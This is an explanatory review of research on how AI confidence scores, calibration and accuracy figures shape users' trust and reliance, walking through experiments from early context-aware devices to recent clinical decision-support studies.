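# How AI confidence scores affect users' trust, and when they outweigh other signs of performance

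## Confidence scores, accuracy figures and the ways trust is measured

A confidence score is an AI system's own estimate of the probability that a particular prediction is correct. Systems that help people make decisions often display the score beside the answer, in the hope that users will follow the answer when the score is high and rely on their own judgement when it is low. Users usually have other information about the system too, especially figures on how often it has been right before, and one number can be high when the other is low.

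Suppose a model predicts whether someone who has just been on a speed date will want to see the other person again. For the couple on the screen, it predicts "yes" with 90% confidence. According to the instructions, its predictions for past couples were right 60% of the time, which is not much better than a coin toss. Should the user treat this "yes" as close to certain, little more than a guess, or something in between?

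A 90% confidence score for one couple and an overall accuracy of 60% can both be correct. If the model gives a score of 90% to a quarter of its predictions and 50% to the rest, and those scores match results, it is right on 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60% of all couples, and the user is right to trust the 90%. But if nearly every prediction has a score of around 90%, the two figures contradict each other, and the accuracy figure is probably the better guide because it comes from measured results. A user looking at the first couple cannot tell which situation holds. An experiment in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) raised the question of whether a confidence score influences users more when they see no accuracy figure.

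### Where a score comes from, and when it is calibrated

A classifier is a model that picks one label from a fixed set, such as "yes" or "no". A neural network of this kind first computes a raw number $z_k$ for each label $k$. A function called softmax then turns the raw numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest probability becomes the prediction, and its probability becomes the score:

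$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model's raw numbers are 2.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the probability of "yes" is $e^{2.2}/(e^{2.2}+1)$, or about 0.90. With only two labels, the model picks the more probable one, so its score cannot fall below 50% and a score of 60% is low.

This calculation doesn't guarantee that the score will match how often the model is right. When the two match, the score is calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the scores are calibrated, we expect 80 of the predictions to be correct. The table below shows a smaller example with two invented models. Both give the same ten answers, so they are right and wrong on the same cases, but they attach different scores.

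| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction correct? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model A's score | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B's score | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both models are 70% accurate. Model A is right on four of the five cases where its score is 80% and on three of the five where its score is 60%, so its scores are calibrated. Model B's scores are too high by 15 points on the first five cases and by 25 points on the other five. The average of those gaps, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, is 20 points. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is the usual measure of how far confidence scores differ from actual accuracy. Model A's expected calibration error is zero.

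Model B's scores could still be useful to a user who knew how far to lower them, because its predictions at 95% are correct more often than its predictions at 85%. A score is worth displaying only if it separates better predictions from worse ones. A model that gave all ten cases a score of 70% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would add nothing to the accuracy figure.

The table is also neater than real results usually are. Five predictions that each have an 80% chance of being right will produce exactly four correct answers only about 41% of the time, so checking calibration properly takes many more cases than ten. In 2017, Guo and colleagues ran such checks and found that the large networks of the time were typically overconfident, and that a simple correction fitted on held-out data fixed most of the problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported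 that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. A user who knows only that a score came from a neural network therefore can't tell whether it is well calibrated.

### Stated and observed accuracy

An accuracy figure covers many cases, so it is the same for an easy case and a hard one. Users can learn about accuracy in two ways. Stated accuracy is the share of correct predictions on past test data, as reported to the user, usually before work begins. Observed accuracy is the share of correct predictions that the user has seen, or heard about, while working with the system. Rechkemmer and Yin gave participants a summary of observed accuracy after 20 cases, whereas Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, told them after each case whether the model had been right.

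Confidence scores, stated accuracy and observed accuracy are performance indicators, meaning information about how good a system is. A cue is anything a user may use to judge a prediction, including performance indicators, explanations and the user's own view of the case.

Stated accuracy comes from test data that may not resemble the user's cases. Observed accuracy usually rests on a small sample. If a model is right 80% of the time in the long run, it will get between 13 and 19 right in about 95% of samples of 20 cases, so the user might see an accuracy of 65% or 95%. The confidence score applies to the case at hand, but it is only an estimate and may be badly calibrated. Rechkemmer and Yin set out much of this reasoning before presenting any results, and concluded that one could defend either prediction, that users would rely on the score because it is more relevant or on accuracy because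 it is more reliable.

### Answer, advice, answer

In most of the experiments, participants study a case and give an answer, see the system's answer with or without a confidence score, and then keep or change their first answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Recent studies that use it include *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), where the cases are personal finance decisions, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where participants also rate their own confidence before and after the advice.

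Participants give a first answer before seeing the system's output so that researchers can distinguish someone who followed the system from someone who would have given the same answer anyway. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently, and plenty of real software shows its output straight away. Rechkemmer and Yin acknowledge that their participants may have judged the model partly by how often it agreed with them, and that showing the model's prediction first might have changed the findings.

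### Four measures of trust

Researchers use the word "trust" for several quantities, and four of them recur throughout this literature:

- Belief is the probability, as the user states it, that a given prediction is correct. The user gives a number between 0 and 1 for each case, and the researcher averages them.
- The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the user's final answer equals the system's.
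- The switch rate looks only at cases where the user first disagreed with the system. It is the share of those in which the user changed to the system's answer.
- Self-reported trust is a rating of trust in the system as a whole, given in a questionnaire, for example on a scale from 1 to 10.

The two behavioural measures are easy to compute by hand. In this example, an invented user works with model A on the ten cases in the earlier table.

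| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's first answer | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Model A's answer | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Model A's score | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| User's final answer | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

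The user's final answer matches the model's in seven of the ten cases (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 9), so the agreement rate is 70%. The user first disagreed with the model in five cases (2, 4, 5, 7 and 10) and switched to its answer in two of them (2 and 4), so the switch rate is 40%.

Another user might agree with the model in seven cases from the start and never change an answer. The agreement rate is again 70%, but the switch rate is zero because the advice had no effect. This is why Zhang and colleagues call switching the stricter measure. It is also noisier. For the first user, a single change of mind moves the switch rate by 20 points and the agreement rate by only 10, because the switch rate is calculated from just the five cases of disagreement. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's answer. For them, the "switch percentage"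 counts all cases, since they could not see whether they disagreed with the model.

Neither rate measures whether the user was right to follow the system. The invented user switched twice, once to a correct answer (case 2) and once to a wrong one (case 4). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore splits the disagreements by whether the system was right. Over-reliance is the share of the system's wrong answers that the user switched to, here one out of two. Under-reliance is the share of its correct answers that the user refused, here two out of three.

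These measures may not capture trust. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, so that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Reliance here means acting on the system's output, whatever the user says about trusting it. Factors such as workload and the user's confidence in their own ability can break the link between trust and reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. The distinction is still standard, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) draws it in the same terms.

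On this scheme, the four measures fall at different points along the chain. Belief concerns a single prediction, self-reported trust is closest to the attitude itself, and agreement and switching are reliance. *Why not both?* (2023) argues that reading either the agreement rate or the switching rate as trust can mislead. Rechkemmer and Yin call all four measures trust, but divide them into "stated" trust (belief and self-report) and "revealed" trust (agreement and switching). A cue could easily change one measure without changing another. For example, a user whose belief in a prediction rises from 55% to 65% may still prefer their own answer.

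The measures also differ in quality. Researchers measure belief for each case, in the same units as the score, but they often measure self-reported trust with a single question at the end of the session. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed 96 papers in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* and regard such improvised single-question ratings as less reliable than validated questionnaires.

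The usual aim is trust calibration, which means relying more on a system where it is likely to be right and less where it is likely to be wrong, so a high value on any of these measures is not in itself a success. Trust calibration is a property of the user's behaviour, unlike the calibration of a score, which is a property of the system's numbers. Zhang and colleagues stress that it also differs from raising trust, since a user who follows all predictions more readily, good and bad alike, has not become more selective. The invented user switched in two of three disagreements at a score of 80% and in neither of the two at 60%. This is consistent with trust calibration, though five disagreements are far too few to establish the pattern.

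### What the experiments compare

"The effect of a confidence score" can mean the effect of showing a score instead of none, or of showing a high score instead of a low one. Studies mix these comparisons, which can give completely different answers. Suppose people who see no scores switch to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, while people who see scores switch in 60% of disagreements when the score is high and 20% when it is low. If high and low scores are equally common, both groups switch 40% of the time on average. Showing scores then has no overall effect on how often people switch, even though they switch 40 percentage points more often when the score is high than when it is low.

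Comparing how people respond to high and low scores can be misleading, because predictions with high scores may concern easier cases, and people might follow them more often even without seeing a score. To address this, Zhang and colleagues included a group that saw no scores and checked whether its behaviour also varied with the hidden score. Rechkemmer and Yin instead showed different people different scores for the same predictions.

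In a between-person design, each participant experiences one condition, and the researcher compares groups. In a within-person design, each participant goes through all the conditions in turn, and the researcher compares people with themselves. Wischnewski and colleagues counted 49 papers of the first type, 25 of the second and 22 that combined them. Within-person designs are usually more precise, but List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, warns that they work only if the effect of one condition does not linger into the next. These designs also let participants compare scores across conditions. Someone who sees scores of 55% and 95% in the same session can tell that 95% is high for this model, while someone who sees only scores above 80% has no low scores for comparison.

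To compare effects across measures with different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If average belief is 0.70 in one group and 0.62 in another, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.16, then d is 0.5. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calls these benchmarks arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. Some within-person studies instead divide by the standard deviation of people's individual changes, which can give a quite different d for the same difference in averages. So one cue can be said to dominate only when it has a larger effect than the other cues on the same measure of trust in the same experiment.

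## Early devices that displayed their own confidence, 2004 to 2016

Much of the early work on displayed confidence came from ubiquitous computing, the study of small computers built into phones and everyday objects. Researchers in this field wanted to build "context-aware" devices, which use sensors to infer what their owner is doing and adapt to it. For example, a phone might infer that its owner is in a lecture and switch to vibrate. Sensors are unreliable, so such a device will sometimes guess wrong. Software can weigh the uncertainty and act on the owner's behalf. In 2004, *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications*, by Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele, proposed showing the uncertainty to the owner instead, because people handle uncertain information well every day. Aviation researchers had already tried similar displays on trained pilots and controllers,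 and Antifakos and his colleagues wanted to know whether untrained people would benefit too.

### Tips of known quality

Their test case was a memory aid. On each trial, 24 students in Zurich saw ten numbers, chosen from 1 to 20, for between 0.2 and 3.2 seconds. The computer then marked some numbers in red as a tip, and the students ticked the ones they thought they had seen. The program included each correct number in the tip with probability $p$ and each other number with probability $1-p$. On average, a tip with $p = 0.9$ marks nine correct numbers and one wrong one, while one with $p = 0.6$ marks six correct and four wrong. Both mark about ten numbers, so a student cannot recognise a poor tip by its length.

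Each student did 180 trials. In half of them, the screen showed whether the tip's quality was low (0.6), medium (0.75) or high (0.9). In the other half, the quality varied in the same way but the screen didn't show it. Twelve students earned two points for each correct number and lost one for each wrong number. The other twelve earned one point and lost two.

These rules make it possible to calculate what the label is worth. Take a student in the second group who remembers nothing and simply copies the tip. The expected score is 9 − 2 = 7 points for a high-quality tip, 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 for a medium one and 6 − 8 = −2 for a low one. Without labels, the best this student can do is copy every tip, for an average of 2.5 points. With labels, the student can skip the low-quality tips and average about 3.2. In general, if a correct number earns $g$ points and a wrong one costs $l$, then ticking a number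 that is right with probability $p$ pays off when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

The threshold is one third for the first group and two thirds for the second. All three kinds of tip are above one third, so a forgetful student in the first group should copy the red numbers regardless of the label. The label should matter more to the second group, which loses more from mistakes.

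The results went in that direction. Students ticked more correct numbers when they could see the label, and the gain was largest for good tips, especially in the group with the heavier penalty. The label also helped more when students had seen the numbers only briefly. Overall, it did not change how many wrong numbers they ticked, which suggests that students without labels had been too cautious with good tips.

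Some of the gain may have come from the steadier quality of the labelled tips. Their quality stayed the same for 30 trials in a row, while that of the unlabelled tips changed from trial to trial, and steady tips may be easier to use. The label was also somewhere between a confidence score and a stated accuracy, because it described a whole run of tips and the researchers explained it to the students as an average number of correct answers.

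In a follow-up experiment, ten students packed numbered sensors into a cardboard box while a computer guessed which set they were packing. They again got more numbers right when they could see the quality of the guesses (0.7 or 0.9). This time the gain did not detectably depend on the quality, though Antifakos and colleagues note that the sample may have been too small to reveal such an effect.

Both experiments measured performance, which can improve without any rise in average trust in the memory aid. A student who follows good tips more often and poor tips less often will score more points.

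### Would you check the phone?

A year later, Antifakos, Kern and colleagues (2005) explicitly studied trust in *Towards Improving Trust in Context-Aware Systems by Displaying System Confidence*, using an imaginary phone that chooses its own ringing mode. First, 12 students watched 94 five-second videos of everyday situations, such as sitting in a tram or studying in a library, and rated how much it would matter to them that the phone chose correctly. The researchers used these ratings to pick ten situations each of low, medium and high importance.

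Another 14 students then went through the 30 situations at confidence levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, once with an on-screen bar showing the phone's confidence and once without. For each video, they marked on a scale from "no" to "yes" whether they would check the mode the phone had selected. A message then told them what the phone had chosen. The researchers assumed that people who trust the phone have no need to check it, so they counted less checking as more trust.

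The program set the confidence level at random, which avoids the problem that high scores may go with easy cases. The students also answered before they knew which mode the phone had picked, so they could not compare its choice with their own.

When the bar was visible, students were less inclined to check at confidence levels of 0.9 and 0.7. At 0.5 this effect disappeared, and the average willingness to check was slightly higher than without the bar. Antifakos and colleagues infer that people who cannot see the phone's confidence assume it is above 0.5. If so, the assumed level was probably below 0.7, since a bar at 0.7 still reassured people. But the researchers offered this explanation after the experiment, and nobody asked the students what they had assumed.

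The paper concludes that displaying confidence increases trust. That holds for an equal mix of confidence levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which averages 0.7. If the researchers had used 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the same students would probably have checked more often with the bar than without it, and the paper would have concluded the opposite.

The students clearly decided mainly by how bad it would be for the phone to ring at the wrong time, and much less by the confidence level on the bar. The F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the random variation in people's answers, was 136 for the importance of the situation and 13 for the confidence level. The exact ratio means little because the researchers had chosen situations that differed widely in importance. The students' answers were also hypothetical, since they were not using a phone in a real lecture.

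### Cheap checks and expensive mistakes

The same kind of calculation as for the memory aid shows when a user should bother to check. If checking costs $c$, a missed mistake costs $L$ and the system is right with probability $p$, then checking pays off when

$$(1-p)\,L > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

If checking an online booking form takes five seconds and sorting out a wrong booking takes ten minutes, a user should check the form whenever the confidence is below a threshold of 1 − 5/600, or about 99%. Most displayed scores would therefore make no difference to what a sensible user does.

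This may explain the least favourable result of the period, which came from a 2006 study by Rukzio, Hamard and colleagues, *Visualization of Uncertainty in Context Aware Mobile Applications*. They tested a phone program that fills in web forms with the owner's name, address and other details. On some forms, the program coloured each of the seven fields green, yellow or red to show how likely the entry was to be correct. Eighteen students each checked 20 forms filled in with their own details. They turned the phone over, looked for wrong entries, turned it back and reported what they had found. Missing a wrong entry or reporting a correct one as wrong counted as an error.

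| Wrong entries on the form | Colours shown? | Errors by participants | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 in 54 forms | 5.2 s |
| None | Yes | 0 in 36 forms | 5.3 to 5.8 s |
| One | No | 1 in 54 forms | 5.7 s |
| One | Yes | 1 in 54 forms | 5.8 s |
| Two | No | 6 in 54 forms | 6.3 s |
| Two | Yes | 13 in 108 forms | 6.7 s |

According to the paper's abstract, users needed slightly more time and made slightly more errors when they could see the colours. The table supports only a weak version of this. The differences in time were not statistically significant. Participants made 14 errors in 198 coloured forms and 7 in 162 plain ones, but a larger share of the coloured forms had two wrong entries, which made them harder. Among forms with the same number of wrong entries, the error rates were almost identical.

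Participants made six errors in 18 forms when one wrong entry was red and the other green, compared with one or two for every other pair of colours. Rukzio and colleagues observed that some people found the red mistake and missed the green one. Perhaps they stopped looking after the colours helped them find one mistake, or perhaps green reassured them. But participants made only two errors in 18 forms when both wrong entries were green, which counts against the second explanation. With so few forms for each pair of colours, the whole difference could be due to chance.

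All 18 participants said they had paid no attention to the colours, although three said they might have noticed them subconsciously. Many said they had checked every field first and then gone back to the red and yellow ones, which would explain the extra time. The researchers had told them at the start that the user must check each form before sending it. A confidence display is of little use when users have to do that and the form takes about five seconds to read.

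Ice on the wings can make an aircraft stall, and a pilot on approach has little time to verify a warning. In the same year, McGuirl and Sarter tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the system's overall reliability, and the other half received continual updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. According to a later summary by Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, in *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information* (2016), that group also estimated the system's accuracy better.

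The pilots in the comparison group had a fixed accuracy figure, unlike the comparison groups in the memory, phone and form-filling experiments, so this experiment tests what a changing confidence figure adds to a fixed one. McGuirl and Sarter argue that operators who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide, case by case, whether to follow its advice. The lower number of stalls supports this argument, but pilots could have achieved this improvement in flying by following the system more when its confidence was high, less when it was low, or both.

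### When the device is unsure

A low confidence level may put people off a system that is working well. Brian Lim and Anind Dey tested this in 2011 with two applications, one that tracked location and one that recognised sounds. They varied how certain the applications were and whether they gave users information about how the applications worked. According to Verame and colleagues, this information improved people's understanding and impression of an application that was mostly confident, but could do harm when an application behaved appropriately while showing mostly low confidence, because users lost trust in what it could do.

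Even perfectly calibrated scores will sometimes put a discouraging number beside a correct action, since about 55 of every 100 predictions marked 55% will be correct. In those cases, the score makes the action look worse than it would have looked alone. Lim and Dey measured people's impressions, but not whether those people would have stopped using the applications.

In a 2013 experiment, Munjal Desai and colleagues asked people to supervise a robot that could drive itself or let them steer. Verame and colleagues report that people who could see the robot's confidence switched between the two modes more than people who could not, and tended to take over the steering when the confidence dropped. The robot's reliability had not changed, so the drop gave them no good reason to intervene. The displayed confidence could therefore change what people did independently of how well the robot was driving.

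### Using the system or leaving it alone

Participants in these experiments had to use the system they were given, whereas people outside the laboratory can ignore a product they don't trust. Verame and colleagues therefore gave 60 people, nearly all from the University of Southampton, a choice between two tasks. They could correct the grammar of a short English paragraph by hand, or work on a computer's transcript of a handwritten page. With each transcript, they could review and correct it, accept it unchecked or leave it alone. The pages were in Filipino, which none of the participants knew, so reviewing a transcript meant comparing it with the original letter by letter.

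The handwriting reader was simulated; a researcher had typed the pages and planted mistakes in them so that every participant used a system of the same quality. Half the participants saw a confidence level for each page, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and the other half saw none. A dashboard showed everyone how many of their submissions had been correct, so participants who saw confidence levels had a second indicator of performance on the screen.

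Participants had half an hour to do up to 30 tasks, under one of three payment schemes. Some received a flat £6. Others earned 50p for each correct page of handwriting and 20p for each correct English paragraph, or the reverse, up to £10. Each cell of the table below shows how many handwriting pages ten people completed.

| Payment scheme | No confidence level | Confidence level shown |
|---|---|---|
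| Flat £6 | 50 | 94 |
| Handwriting pays more | 184 | 194 |
| English paragraphs pay more | 28 | 66 |

Participants who saw confidence levels devoted a larger share of their tasks to the handwriting pages and accepted a larger share unchecked. Both effects were statistically significant. Judging by the table, the display had the most effect when people had little other reason to use the reader, and almost none when the pay already favoured it. The researchers tested for this difference and found none that was reliable, but with ten people per group they could easily have missed one.

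People who accepted pages unchecked did so mostly at the top two of the five confidence levels, with an average of 55% of these acceptances at "very high" and 30% at "high". This looks like good trust calibration, although the levels matched the planted mistakes only roughly. People favoured the "very high" pages, which had an average of 0.16 wrong characters each, over the "high" pages, which had none. They could hardly have noticed such a small difference, so they were presumably going by the label.

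In interviews, 17 of the 30 people who saw the confidence levels said pages marked "high" or "very high" were very accurate. Fifteen of them did those pages first to save effort, and the other two started with low-confidence pages because they wanted a challenge. Seven people considered the levels unimportant, and six did only English paragraphs. Verame and colleagues conclude that these 13 people did not use the levels, and attribute this to a general distrust of such software. That explanation fits the seven who considered the levels unimportant better than the six who did only English paragraphs, who had less reason to look at the levels and may simply have preferred English. Most people in the flat-rate scheme and the scheme that favoured English said the English paragraphs were easier and quicker.

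Participants who saw no confidence levels had to judge the reader in other ways. One said she would not rely on it because word processors usually give her wrong suggestions in foreign languages. Eight people in this group accepted pages without checking them. Some were gambling, some were running out of time, and three were bored and wanted to try the software. A researcher looking only at the click record might have mistaken these decisions for trust.

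The display had no detectable effect on earnings, time per task or the number of tasks people got right. The researchers suggest that people may have spent the time they saved unproductively, and that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. The experiment's rules may also explain this result. Reviewing a page took about 50 seconds, so a person could review 30 pages in 25 minutes, within the half hour allowed. Where handwriting paid more, 20 correct pages were enough to reach the £10 limit. People who accepted pages unchecked therefore had little use for the time they saved. In the scheme that favoured English paragraphs, participants earned an average of £9.52, which left almost no room for improvement.

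Across both groups, 79% of the pages that people accepted unchecked were correct, and the published totals imply that about 82% of the pages they reviewed were correct. The comparison isn't a fair test of reviewing, because people tended to review pages with more mistakes. But it suggests that people who skipped the review where confidence was high lost little accuracy.

### The level on display and the meaning of trust

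These results are easier to reconcile if we compare the displayed confidence with what the user would have assumed without it. People who see no figure still have a rough idea of how reliable a device is. A displayed level above that idea should make them rely on the device more, and a level below it should make them rely on it less. Either change affects their behaviour only if it changes whether they think checking is worthwhile. On this account, the phone's bar reduced checking at 0.7 and 0.9 because students had assumed something lower, and the colours on the web forms did little because people meant to check every field anyway. None of these experiments was designed to test this account, and none measured the starting assumption directly.

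The account also implies that displaying confidence does not always increase trust, since the average effect depends on how often the system is confident. Later summaries of the early work omit this point. Verame and colleagues write that students in the phone experiment were more willing to review the settings when they could see the system's confidence, especially when it was low. But the phone paper reports that students checked less overall, and less at two of the three confidence levels. Verame and colleagues also cite the form-filling experiment twice, once as evidence that the display slowed people down and caused errors, and once among studies in which it improved performance.

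The experiments also recorded different things, and each measure can change for reasons that have little to do with trust.

| Device | What the researchers recorded | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | Numbers correctly and wrongly ticked | Better use of good tips, with no change in average trust |
| Phone | Stated willingness to check the ringing mode | How much a wrong ring would matter |
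| Icing aid | Stalls | How well the pilot handles the aircraft |
| Form filler | Time taken and errors made | Distraction by the colours |
| Location and sound applications | Understanding and impressions | Whether the application behaved appropriately |
| Handwriting reader | Pages completed and pages accepted unchecked | Pay, effort, boredom and lack of time |

Only some of these quantities match the measures that later researchers use. Accepting a page unchecked is reliance, and an impression of an application is close to self-reported trust. The students with the phone reported how they expected to act, which is neither. In the memory, phone, form-filling and handwriting experiments, the researchers did not ask participants how likely they thought a particular output was to be correct. A student who would not check the phone at 0.9 may have believed the phone had chosen the right mode,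 or may have thought it was probably wrong and not cared.

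## Experiments in which trust rose and fell with the score

Researchers simulated much of the technology in the early experiments, including the phone and the handwriting reader. Zhang and colleagues, at IBM Research, instead trained a real classifier and checked that its confidence scores matched its accuracy. They recorded, for each case, whether people switched from their own answer to the model's.

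### Guessing incomes with a model

The 72 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They used profiles of people from the 1994 US census to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. A profile listed eight attributes, including age, occupation and marital status. Beside each attribute, participants saw how many out of ten people with that attribute earned over $50,000, for example five for executives and managers and two for people who worked 40 hours a week. Participants had to work out for themselves how to combine the eight numbers. They received a fixed $3, plus five cents for each correct final answer and minus two cents for each wrong one.

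Each participant did 20 practice cases and then 40 test cases. The experiment varied three things, making eight combinations with nine people in each. Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as a message that the model's prediction is "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the rest had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Half worked with a model that lacked the most important attribute, marital status, and were told so. Everyone got feedback after each case, so the score was never the only sign of how well the model was doing.

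The researchers drew eight test cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. The full model was right 84% of the time on ordinary test data but only 75% of the time on this sample, which had a larger share of low-confidence cases. We would expect 75% accuracy from calibrated scores spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

### What the scores changed

People switched to the model's prediction, or handed over the case, more often when they saw scores (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect. With 36 people in each group, the effect was about 0.5 in Cohen's d, but the data are compatible with anything from almost 0 to about 1.

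The effect depended heavily on the score (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). Above 80%, people who saw the score switched clearly more often than people who did not. Between 50% and 80% there was little difference, though below 60% those who saw it seemed to switch slightly less. This finding is much firmer than the overall increase because every participant worked on cases from all five bands, so the researchers could compare each person's choices across bands.

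Among participants who saw no scores, the switch rate did not vary significantly with the hidden score (p = .126), so the pattern came from displaying the scores and not from the cases themselves. The agreement rate, a less strict measure, showed a weaker version of the same pattern (F(4,256) = 3.82, p = .005).

People who decided without seeing the model's answers responded to the scores in much the same way, and they can't have been following answers that merely looked plausible. Knowing that the model had no data on marital status made no detectable difference either (p = .79). Ignoring the gap was reasonable, since the reduced model was right on 83% of ordinary test cases, one percentage point less than the full model.

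Switching increased mainly in the top two bands, so the size of the overall increase depended on the mix of scores, as in the phone experiment. An ordinary sample of cases would have had more scores in those bands and probably produced a larger average increase.

### Why the answers did not get better

Participants' first answers were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's. Their final accuracy was about the same with and without scores. Zhang and colleagues had expected scores to improve it, because people would follow the model where it was likely to be right, use their own judgement where it was less likely, and so do better than the model alone in the low-confidence bands.

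The researchers think this happened because the same cases were hard for both people and the model. People usually agreed with the model already when its score was high, so there were few answers to change. Their own answers were no improvement when the score was low, because they were less accurate than the model in all five score bands, although the gap was smaller in the low ones.

A little arithmetic shows how much this limits the benefit. Suppose that in some band people's own accuracy is $h$, the model's is $m$, and people switch in a share $s$ of disagreements. If they are equally likely to switch whether the model is right or wrong, their final accuracy is

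$$h + s\,(m-h).$$

Final accuracy is $h$ for someone who never switches and $m$ for someone who always does. Since $m$ was larger than $h$ in every band, more switching would have raised accuracy even at scores of 50–60%. Switching less at low scores is good trust calibration by the usual definition, but here it could only lower accuracy. Across all bands, the gap between $m$ and $h$ was ten points, so even if scores had raised the switch rate by 20 points everywhere, final accuracy would have risen by only two points, which an experiment with 72 people could easily miss.

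To outperform the model, people would have to recognize the disagreements in which they were more likely to be right. The participants had little basis for doing so, because the numbers beside each attribute came from the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores might improve decisions when the person and the model have different information.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment with 703 people that supports this idea but adds a condition. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The three main groups had the same AI, with perfectly calibrated scores, and differed only in which 21 cards the players saw. One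 group saw a random sample. A second saw a sample that exaggerated how the pile differed from the AI's estimate. The third saw a misleading sample, in which piles with fewer red cards tended to be represented by more red cards than other piles with the same AI score.

When their first guess was the worse bet, players in the first two groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than the misled players did. So the same calibrated scores helped people more when their own evidence pointed the right way. The researchers then adjusted the AI's scores to account for the misled players' confidence, which raised the share of good final guesses by about two percentage points.

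### Clinicians and breast scans

The people who predicted incomes were beginners, but *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) tested 28 health professionals, about 60% of them radiologists. They classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant, first ten images alone and then four sets of ten with an AI system that was 81% accurate. In the first of these four sets, they saw only the system's suggested diagnosis. In the second, they also saw its probability for each of the three options, and in the last two, they saw where it had located the tumour as well. After each suggestion, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted the system and how much they agreed with it.

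The researchers called a score high if it was at least 90% and low otherwise. Compared with suggestions shown without scores, low scores reduced trust by 0.16 points (p = .023) and agreement by 0.19 (p = .005), and clinicians took longer to diagnose. High scores raised trust by 0.10 points and agreement by 0.11, but neither increase was statistically significant. The abstract nevertheless states that high scores "substantially increased trust".

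These results point in the same direction as the income experiment, but the design is weaker. All clinicians went through the sets in the same order, and they had the least experience with the system during the set without scores. The researchers did not record the AI's confidence for that set, so they could not check, as Zhang and colleagues did, whether people would have distrusted the low-confidence suggestions without seeing a score. Clinicians may have given lower ratings partly because the image was unclear or the suggestion looked wrong.

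Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high scores made clinicians over-reliant and lowered their diagnostic accuracy, but the printed figures are hard to accept. They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = .020) and by 8.7 points with low scores (p = .675). If both pairs were correct, the estimate for low scores would be about 30 times less precise than the one for high scores, whereas the two estimates are about equally precise for trust, agreement and time. Swapping either the two drops or the two p-values would remove the mismatch. If the paper swapped the p-values, the significant drop belongs to low scores, where the system was presumably wrong more often, and there is no longer evidence for over-reliance.

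A larger study of doctors found that the AI's confidence had no effect on trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with an AI system that displayed its confidence together with an explanation. Average trust was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Trust depended far more on whether clinicians agreed with the system's diagnosis. Across the phases with AI support, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. Clinicians may have paid little attention to the score because they had an explanation to examine, but the experiment could not test this because no group saw scores alone.

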